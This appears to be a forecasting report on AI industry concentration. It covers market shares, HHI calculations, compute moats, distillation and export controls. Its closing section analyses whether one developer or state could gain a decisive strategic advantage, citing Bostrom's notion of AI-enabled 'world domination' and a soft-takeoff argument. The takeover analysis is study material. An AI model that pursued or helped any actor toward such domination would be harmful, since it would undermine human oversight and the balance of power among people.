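The figures marked "at least" leave out firms whose shares the sources do not give. Most of the measures still put the market near or above 1,800, but the leading firm depends on the measure. A regulator worried about a dominant AI developer could therefore find evidence against any of four companies. Google has 9% of businesses' API spending and perhaps half of the world's tokens. Anthropic leads on spending but is the main agent platform at only 11% of the businesses in Marshall's survey.

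Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies take 70% of business spending on AI coding tools and that one of them has more than half of the market, so the HHI must be at least 50² + 20² = 2,900. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) calculated an HHI for each type of use on OpenRouter in 2025 and found that a few commercial developers dominated translation, programming, and legal and health tasks.

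### Changes of leader since 2023

A leading firm's market share at one date cannot show whether its lead is secure. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026), of Japan's competition authority, proposes a dashboard of six indicators: market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs. Aoki says the weight on each indicator should vary between technologies and over time, so the dashboard does not produce a single score.

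Market mobility has been high. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives businesses' spending shares for 2023 to 2025, and its 2025 figures match Menlo's.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Three together | HHI from these three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% | 69% | 2,693 |
| 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 88% | 2,770 |
| 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | 95% | 4,067 |

Concentration can increase along with turnover at the top. OpenAI lost its lead, and Google tripled its share and then lost more than half of it. But the same three companies held a growing share of the total, and the leader in 2026 was slightly larger than the leader in 2023.

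*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the HHI for running AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13%. Du gives no source for the market shares, so this evidence of falling concentration deserves less weight. Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", which is true only under the 2010 thresholds. The series also ends before most of Anthropic's growth this year. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

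Other sources show leads changing within months. Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards, tracks which AI companies its 70,000 American business customers pay. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on that measure in May 2026, but OpenAI was growing faster in the third quarter (Сизов, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, 2026). On 30 November, customers on OpenRouter spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter*, 2026). Google's share of the two companies' combined sales there had risen by more than 10 percentage points in a week, after it released a new model (Radar Digital, *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026*, 2026).

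Open-weight models show how quickly a trend towards more competition can reverse. Using OpenRouter data to November 2025, *State of AI* (2026) found that no model had more than 25% of open-weight tokens and described a "decisive shift toward market fragmentation". The lead then passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, and later to models from other Chinese companies, according to the investor Tunguz. In the week ending 1 November 2026, a single DeepSeek model handled about a quarter of all open and closed tokens on OpenRouter, a record according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一*.

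### Entrants and takeovers

New developers keep entering the market. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that about 1.8 new models a day joined the platform in 2026. Amazon's Ergo joined in early December. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that, by late November, Chinese models had led in token volume on OpenRouter for 30 straight weeks.

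Measured by revenue, the entrants would mostly fail the CMA's test that entry be timely, likely and sufficient. They entered in time, but You and Bye's figures suggest that none of the specialists grew large enough to replace the competition that would be lost if OpenAI or Anthropic disappeared. Measured by tokens instead, DeepSeek easily passes the test.

Some developers have also lost their independence. xAI, which develops Grok, has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (2026). SpaceX then bought the coding tool Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (2026).

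Neither purchase raised the HHI for AI models, because SpaceX had no share of that market before it bought xAI, and Cursor was a coding tool. But the Cursor deal gave a model developer direct access to programmers, who might otherwise have chosen among several companies' models. A purchase of OpenRouter, which makes it easier to switch between models, could raise a similar concern. The payments company Stripe was reportedly in talks to buy it for about $10 billion, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

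### Why a few firms might keep the market

A developer pays a model's training cost once, however many customers use it. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 10 million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, while one with 40 million has to recover only $250. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) therefore predicted that the most capable models would have "a tendency towards natural monopoly", meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Three years later, no developer is close to a monopoly on any of the measures above, though the forecast gave no date. So far, it has been more accurate to predict that a few firms would lead than to predict a single leader.

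Rapid growth in demand might seem to make room for more firms. Roughly, the number of developers that a market can support is

$$N \approx \frac{m \times S}{F}$$

where *S* is total spending, *m* is the part of it left after the cost of running and selling the models, and *F* is what each developer must spend on training to keep up. If customers spend $100 billion, half of it is left over and keeping up costs $10 billion, there is room for five developers. If spending doubles, there is room for ten. But if the leaders respond by training models that cost twice as much, there is still room for only five.

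Menlo estimates that the industry earns $1.70 in revenue for every dollar it spends developing models. If running and selling the models used up half of that revenue, 85 cents would be left for each dollar of development, and some developers would need outside money to survive. Few can raise as much as Anthropic, which sought $56 billion to $62.5 billion from its share offering in November (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). The Spanish research foundation Funcas compares AI with cloud computing, where several companies succeed but "only those able to sustain massive investment can compete" (Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026)).

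Companies that already have users have another advantage. Since mid-2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others have released personal agents that can shop, book and send messages for their users. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that help the companies' assistants, for instance by sharing data or steering users towards them. Colville wrote the article to promote a report calling for action against such concentration, but his argument fits the history of search, in which Google paid billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine.

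Businesses rarely switch AI model providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Fideres' *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* attributes this to what companies build around a model, such as automated workflows and staff training. Some products keep customers better than others, since Marshall found that 69% of businesses that use OpenAI's agent tools make them their main platform, compared with 38% for Anthropic's.

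*Competition in GenAI*, by the think tank cep, adds network effects and ownership of several layers of the industry to the list of risks. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) offers some support from the wider economy. It found that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is concentrated in a few firms, although this is a correlation and causation could run in either direction.

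### Why they might lose it

The low rate of switching matters less if customers use several suppliers at once. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that businesses seldom replace one developer with another but often add one. Borri and colleagues found that 70% of OpenRouter accounts use at least two providers and that the average account uses more than five models. People join OpenRouter to use several models, so the figures for all businesses are probably lower. When customers do split their work, a developer that raises its price can lose some of that work even if no customer leaves entirely.

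Prices are also falling, which is hard to reconcile with strong market power. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, partly because customers moved to cheaper models. Anthropic's filing is better evidence because it concerns one company's prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced the company's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or 3.5%. However, Du finds almost no steady decline in the price of the strongest models since 2020, while the price of cheap models has halved roughly every 13 months.

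Much of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, which now handle 78% of OpenRouter's tokens, up from 31% a year earlier. Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of the spending there, which implies they cost about ten times as much per token. In Menlo's data on businesses, open models have 19% of use and 4% of spending, which implies a price ratio of nearly six. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), companies including Amazon and the chip maker AMD argued that open-weight AI strengthens competition. These companies have a commercial interest in cheap models because they sell the computing power that runs them.

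The gap in capability also seems to be narrowing. *Open Weight Models* (2026), by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, says the best American models are all closed but open-weight ones have been catching up. Fideres says frontier models overtake one another every few months. ICLE, the law and economics centre, concludes that rapid entry makes durable market power hard to predict. The same uncertainty applies to predictions that competition will last.

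### Four futures

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, divides the disagreement into two questions: how interchangeable models will become, and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. The possible answers give four scenarios. He does not estimate their likelihood, so the last column only illustrates how likely the claim about 2028 would be if each scenario were under way by then.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of entry | Who does well | Chance that the claim comes true |
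|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big AI | No | High | A few frontier developers | 90% |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very large producers and the owners of infrastructure | 65% |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Low | Firms with data that others lack | 50% |
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers of applications | 30% |

If each scenario has a 25% chance, the claim is 59% likely. Someone who thinks entry will stay expensive might give Big AI 45%, Brent Crude AI 30% and the other two 12.5% each, which makes the claim 70% likely.

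Gahntz, an adviser to a fund that promotes economic democracy, argues that only the Big AI scenario justifies the high valuations of frontier developers. He also expects the suppliers of chips and computing power to do well in all four scenarios. The industry as a whole could therefore stay just as concentrated even if model developers became less so.

### A probability for the claim

Earlier markets that were already concentrated can serve as a reference class. In American web search, smartphone software and mobile networks, and in British social networks, a few firms kept at least 75% of each market for several years.

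With a uniform prior, four out of four gives a mean estimate of 83%, with a 90% chance that the true rate is between 55% and 99%. The estimate is probably too high, because regulators and researchers pay most attention to markets where dominance lasts. None of the four markets grew as fast as AI.

For the claim to fail, developers outside the top three would have to go from about 5% of API spending to more than 25% by 2028. If they did it with open-weight models at today's relative prices, those models would have to go from 19% of businesses' use to about 65%. A rise of that size took less than a year on OpenRouter, so it is possible, but OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most. Several open-weight developers would have to succeed together, because a single successful one would join the top three.

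Other parts of the record give reasons for caution. Only one of the four scorable warnings about AI partnerships came true, partly because developers found new suppliers faster than officials expected. The 95% starting share comes from an investor, but the claim would be true today even if that figure were 10 points too high.

Given this evidence, the chance that three developers will receive at least 75% of businesses' API spending in 2028 is about 70%, with a reasonable range of 60% to 80%. The range is based more on today's shares and the four earlier markets than on any regulator's warning. The estimate should rise to about 85% if independent figures still show the top three above 85% at the end of 2027, and fall to a little under 50% otherwise.

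The same claim about tokens on OpenRouter deserves a probability of only about 30%. DeepSeek and the next two developers now have less than 60% of those tokens, and the leading developer has changed several times since 2025.

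## Judging a claim that computing power keeps rivals out

The 70% estimate for 2028 leaves room for developers outside the top three to catch up. Catching up would be much harder if the leaders had a compute moat, a lasting barrier to rivals created by the cost or control of the computing power AI needs. The claim that such a moat exists has four linked parts.

- The best models need ever more computing power.
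- Few companies can pay for it.
- Followers cannot reach the same capability cheaply later.
- The owners of chips and data centres can withhold them from rivals, and do.

The claim about followers matters most, because a barrier that rivals can cross cheaply a few months later is only a delay.

### Whether the best models need more computing power

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that if this growth continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much computing power as in early 2026.

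A single model can break the trend toward training with more computing power. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more computing power again.

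The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five models. The last column is its capabilities index, which combines results from more than 50 tests.

| Model | Released | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4 | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
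| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Training Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computing power as training Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scored slightly higher. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but the ratio would have to be off by a factor of more than 86 to reverse the comparison. The figures also leave out experiments, which use more of a developer's computing power than final training runs do, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

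Over longer periods, the link between computing power and capability looks stronger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated that two changes in method could explain most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more computing power in larger training runs. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design that current language models use. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the switch cut the computing power needed in the paper's experiments by a factor of 6.3 at one scale and 26 at a scale 30 times larger. Epoch AI cautions that the paper extrapolated from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

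The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) implies that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. It assumes that software improvements cannot accelerate without more computing power, an assumption some researchers dispute. Together, this evidence suggests computing power determines how fast the whole field advances but is a poor guide to which of two models is better.

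### Who can pay for it

Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while computing power has grown about 5-fold. Computing power has grown faster because each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance every year (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5).

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI took from news reports. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on all computing and infrastructure, up from $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*). A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front, and OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

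Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers were using in December 2025, measured in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
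| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so ownership is a separate question. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth, which leaves about 36% for the other three. Since Google owned the most, the five companies contribute between about 1,160 and 1,470 to the HHI. All other owners together held 29%, so unless one of them is very large, the total is below the US threshold of 1,800. By this measure, ownership of AI chips is much less concentrated than businesses' API spending, where the HHI is about 4,070.

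The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a well-funded newcomer could still find some to rent, but that may change. In an illustration from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total, grow their computing power a third faster than the world does, and reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their computing power every year only if the industry more than doubled its investment annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

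Companies trailing the AI leaders have far less money. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they cannot close the spending gap with sales revenue alone. Few companies can therefore pay for the largest training runs, though at least five can.

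### A moat as a delay

A follower with less computing power can still reach the leader's present level later, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Suppose that the leader has *R* times as much computing power, and that the effective computing power a fixed budget buys grows *G*-fold a year. After *t* years, the follower's budget buys $G^t$ times as much as it does now. It reaches the leader's present level when $G^t = R$, which gives

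$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

If the leader has 10 times as much and *G* is 4, the delay is ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.7 years.

Ten is a reasonable figure for the gap between the leaders and many Chinese or open-weight developers. *G* is much harder to estimate. An older study covering 2012 to 2023 found that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability about threefold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is now tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, published a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Based on the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025, its estimate ranges from 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how one averages the results.

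Cheaper chips multiply these figures by about 1.5, so *G* is about 3 with twofold software progress, a little over 4 with threefold, and 15 with tenfold. The table shows the delay in months.

| Leader's advantage | *G* = 3 | *G* = 4 | *G* = 15 | *G* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 times | 25 | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| 30 times | 37 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

Increasing the leader's advantage tenfold, from 3 to 30, only triples the delay, while varying *G* across its plausible range changes the delay almost fourfold. Anyone who claims that computing power will keep rivals out for long should therefore estimate *G*, but few do.

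The formula assumes that the follower's budget stays the same, but most followers spend more each year. If a follower's spending grows 3.5-fold a year, as leaders' training costs have, and software improves tenfold, its effective computing power grows by 3.5 × 1.49 × 10, or about 52-fold a year. It reaches the leader's present level in seven months. The leader will have advanced by then, so the follower stays about seven months behind as long as both keep up the pace.

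The formula also leaves out the possibility that a lead helps the leader pull further ahead. Better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and the leader can use its best models to speed up its research. If the tenfold advantage doubled every year while the follower still grew 52-fold, the lag would lengthen by about two months a year. Epoch AI thinks the gains from using AI in research are small so far but will probably become much larger in the next few years.

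New methods may also help most in large training runs, in which case *G* is lower for a company that can afford only small ones. The formula covers what a model can do, not whether anyone buys it.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute have each measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the institute's results.

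| Date | What the tests covered | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months | AI Security Institute |
| September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photos | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

These lags are close to the seven months the formula gives when the follower's budget grows, and far shorter than the 20 months it gives with a fixed budget and a *G* of 4.

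The general-capability figures probably make followers look better than they are. In May the gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the leading models' average gain of about 14 points a year. Developers can also tune models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would actually be nearly eight.

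Someone who only needs an older level of capability can buy it cheaply. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell fivefold to tenfold a year from 2024 to 2025, and attributed about threefold of this to better algorithms. Prices fell fastest at the highest scores, by about 31-fold a year on one test of difficult science questions, compared with 1.7-fold at the lowest scores. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found larger falls, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it measured the price per token. *The Price of Progress* measured the price of finishing the whole test, for which newer models use more tokens. That measure is more useful to someone who wants work done.

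The most advanced models do not get cheaper to run in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that their cost on these tests had stayed the same or risen, because better models are larger and reason for longer. The claim that followers cannot catch up cheaply is false for any fixed level of capability, but the leaders keep several months in which nobody else can sell the best models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts his estimate with Kimi K3, a model the Chinese developer Moonshot released ten weeks later that rivalled the best American models on key tests. But Moonshot's success was in general capability. In October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber tests, also Chinese, lagged by six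 to seven months, which was within Amodei's range. His forecast holds up because he specified the skills and the length of the lag.

### DeepSeek as a test of predictions

R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, contradicted the belief that the best AI had to come from American giants (The Star's *China steals a march on US in tech title race* (2025)). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, estimates from a chart that R1 reduced the American lead on Epoch AI's index to about 3 points, from about 26 in September 2023.

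Many investors then came to believe the opposite, that developers would need far fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day. That prediction also failed, since the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year. The American lead had widened again to about 9 points by November 2025. In mid-2026 Kimi K3 scored 158, 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166.

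Both groups seem to have treated one release as a trend. R1 copied the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering and which OpenAI had introduced only four months earlier. Knowing that something is possible makes it much easier to reproduce, and several other developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

The delay formula would have done badly here as well. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. By the formula, DeepSeek could have caught up in four months only if effective computing power were growing a thousandfold a year. The formula works better for steady progress than for the months after a breakthrough, when followers can gain a lot by copying one idea.

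R1's test scores were also a poor guide to its commercial importance. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, open-weight models from 2026 that can do many of the coding and agent tasks from which Anthropic earns its revenue. A forecast in January 2025 that DeepSeek would soon take the leaders' business customers would have been wrong for at least 18 months.

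### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The technique is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

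People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Kimi K3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation contributed little, if anything, to the Kimi K3 model.

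Anthropic says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are allegations by a competitor, and the figures cover different periods.

If distillation explained most of the progress, the companies that did the most of it should have the best models. On these figures, Moonshot built the strongest open-weight model with about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba, and DeepSeek caused the greatest alarm with a tiny fraction as many. Four companies are too few to be conclusive, and they may also have used other American models, but the figures fit poorly with the official's view. The timing also fits poorly, because the gap narrowed most between September 2023 and January 2025,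 before the largest campaign that Anthropic reported, which ran from April to June 2026. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, accepts that convergence does not show what caused it.

Epoch AI concluded, from patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Smaller models also gain less from it. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on a mathematics test on which R1 scored 79.8%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9%. Copying answers also does not replace the large-scale training by trial and error that developers need to produce good reasoning.

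Suppose distillation reduces an effective gap of 10 to about 3. With 52-fold annual growth, the formula gives a lag of a little over three months instead of seven. Ending distillation completely would then roughly double the lag but would not make it permanent. Leaders could gain part of that increase themselves by selling their best models only to selected customers, though they would lose revenue.

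### Who withholds computing power

The CMA warned in 2024 that companies might restrict rivals' access to computing power. The large owners could do this, because OpenAI and Anthropic own so little of the computing power they use. But in their cloud partnerships, these owners have mostly found it more profitable to rent to rivals. Even xAI, which competes with Anthropic, agreed to rent it all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

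A shortage of computing power may do more to keep small developers out than suppliers' refusals to provide it. By May 2026, the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)). According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly become interested in owning computing power. That would protect them from a future refusal but wouldn't help smaller developers.

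The United States withholds computing power from China by restricting sales of advanced AI chips, and on 16 November 2026 it said it would tighten the limits further. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic had called in July for tighter controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but that does not make it wrong about the security risks.

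A competition regulator would usually miss a barrier created by a government, because the regulator judges whether foreclosure is likely by considering whether a company could cut off its rivals and would profit from doing so. A government can cut off a whole country's developers from chips even when every chip seller would rather keep selling to them.

Export controls can affect both numbers in the delay formula. Suppose they widen the leaders' advantage from 10-fold to 30-fold. If followers' effective computing power still grows 52-fold a year, the delay rises from seven months to ten. If the controls also stop followers from spending more on computing each year, growth falls to about 15-fold and the delay rises to 15 months. A change in US policy alone can therefore double the delay.

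US export controls on chips may also have increased competition. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how Chinese developers have built their strategy around open models and rapid adoption. It does not settle whether they preferred this strategy or adopted it because they were short of chips. If the shortage pushed them towards cheap open-weight models, the controls helped create the price competition that now limits the leading American companies.

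Forecasts about the controls themselves are uncertain. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gap in computing power between the two countries was unlikely to narrow for two or three years, but it was unsure about the longer run. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, and China may learn to make better chips itself. As with Dish's mobile network, the outcome also depends on what the government decides later.

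### Entry and growth

KPMG's review of British mergers found that regulators generally predicted entry from related markets well but overlooked barriers to expansion. The CMA's April 2024 technical paper on AI reported that, of the 73 models released in the previous six months and classed as open or closed, 52 were open-source. It also reported that developers were making small models that did well on some tests. CMA officials therefore knew that newcomers could build capable models. Entrants did come from related markets. Alibaba, for example, already ran a large cloud business.

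Expansion is harder because a developer also needs computing power to serve its customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power may be able to train a good model, but it cannot serve as many people unless its model needs much less computing power to run.

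The Competition Commission wrongly expected growing demand to make up for London car clubs' lack of parking. A regulator could make a similar mistake about AI, because more demand does not immediately lead to more chips.

Developers of open-weight models need less computing power of their own, because anyone with chips can run the models. DeepSeek, for example, does not need enough for all its users if cloud companies serve them. This lets a model spread quickly, but the cloud companies may keep most of the revenue, leaving the developer less to spend on its next model. Model quality alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a follower will become a large competitor.

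### Two claims about 2028

A strong version of the moat claim is that, on 31 December 2028, every developer outside the five in the earlier table will be at least 12 months behind the best publicly available model on Epoch AI's index. The claim would fail if just one of them, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Amazon or Microsoft, were less than 12 months behind. The lags in the table above were all seven months or less, but the 26-point gap in 2023 shows that long lags are possible. If followers' effective computing power keeps growing 52-fold a year, the leaders would need an advantage of about 52 times to stay 12 months ahead. If that growth fell to 15-fold, they would need an advantage of about 15 times.

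The claim is about 20% likely to be true, with a reasonable range of 10% to 35%. If the lag in general capability exceeds eight months at the end of 2027, the estimate should rise to about 50%, and otherwise fall to about 10%. These estimates imply a 25% chance that the lag will be that long, which seems reasonable given tighter export controls and the growing use of AI in research.

A weaker claim, about 85% likely to be true, is that one of the five will have the best publicly available model on that date. American models led in all six of SCSP's snapshots from September 2023 to November 2025, and no follower has had a comparable amount of computing power. Someone who says that computing power keeps rivals out may mean this claim or the stronger one that nobody else will get close. The evidence for a lead of several months does not support the stronger claim.

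## Judging a claim that one developer or state will gain a decisive advantage

A decisive advantage is a lead that would let its holder overpower others. A developer could have the best AI model in 2028 without having such a lead. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other things large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, starts from this definition.

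Dominating a market is different from having a decisive advantage. A company that sold every AI model in the world would give the market an HHI of 10,000, but it would still have to obey the courts, and a government could break it up. A state might gain a decisive advantage without selling anything. The definition also requires only the ability to dominate, so an actor could have a decisive advantage and never use it, and nobody else might ever learn whether the claim that it had one was true.

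### Who makes the claim

Most people who make this claim are researchers. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* says that much thinking about AI policy assumes a big enough lead would let one actor disempower all its opponents. It is the first post in a series that examines the possible routes to such an advantage one at a time.

AI companies and governments tend to make weaker claims. In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published *From AGI to ASI*. According to a Chinese news article, 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), they argued that superintelligence could emerge even if models never got beyond human level, because developers could run more and more copies. A thousand copies growing tenfold a year would become 100 million in five years. This argument does not address who would control the AI.

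The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) refers to "American AI dominance" and describes how the Industrial Revolution let some economies pull away from the rest. But the administration wants to achieve that dominance partly by exporting American technology, which would also help other countries use and copy it.

None of the competition regulators' statements about AI discussed earlier amounts to a claim that one developer or state will gain a decisive advantage. The CMA's warning that a market could tip to one provider was about competition for customers, so it is not official support for that claim.

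### From a small lead to a large one

The usual argument has four steps: one actor gets slightly ahead in AI, its AI systems speed up its research, its lead over rivals widens, and it turns its better AI into military, economic or political power before anyone else can respond.

Suppose that developer A is three months ahead of developer B. A reaches the point at which AI does most of its research, and from then on it works five times as fast as today. B reaches the same point three months later. In those three months A has made

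$$3 \text{ months} \times 5 = 15 \text{ months}$$

of progress at today's pace. If B now also works five times as fast, the gap stays at 15 months of progress, although B is still only three months behind on the calendar.

A 15-month lead is large but probably not decisive. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, it would equal about 17 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Few people would expect a company with GPT-6 Astra to overpower a world that had only GPT-5. The argument for a decisive advantage requires research to speed up much more than fivefold, keep accelerating, or reach a level where a little more capability brings a lot more power.

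### Whether a gradual take-off could be enough

Many critics of Bostrom expect AI to advance gradually in many companies and countries at once, so that nobody gets far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that progress would be gradual but disputed the conclusion. He assumed, following the researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

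His argument starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. A 30-year lead would then have been enough for conquest. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be.

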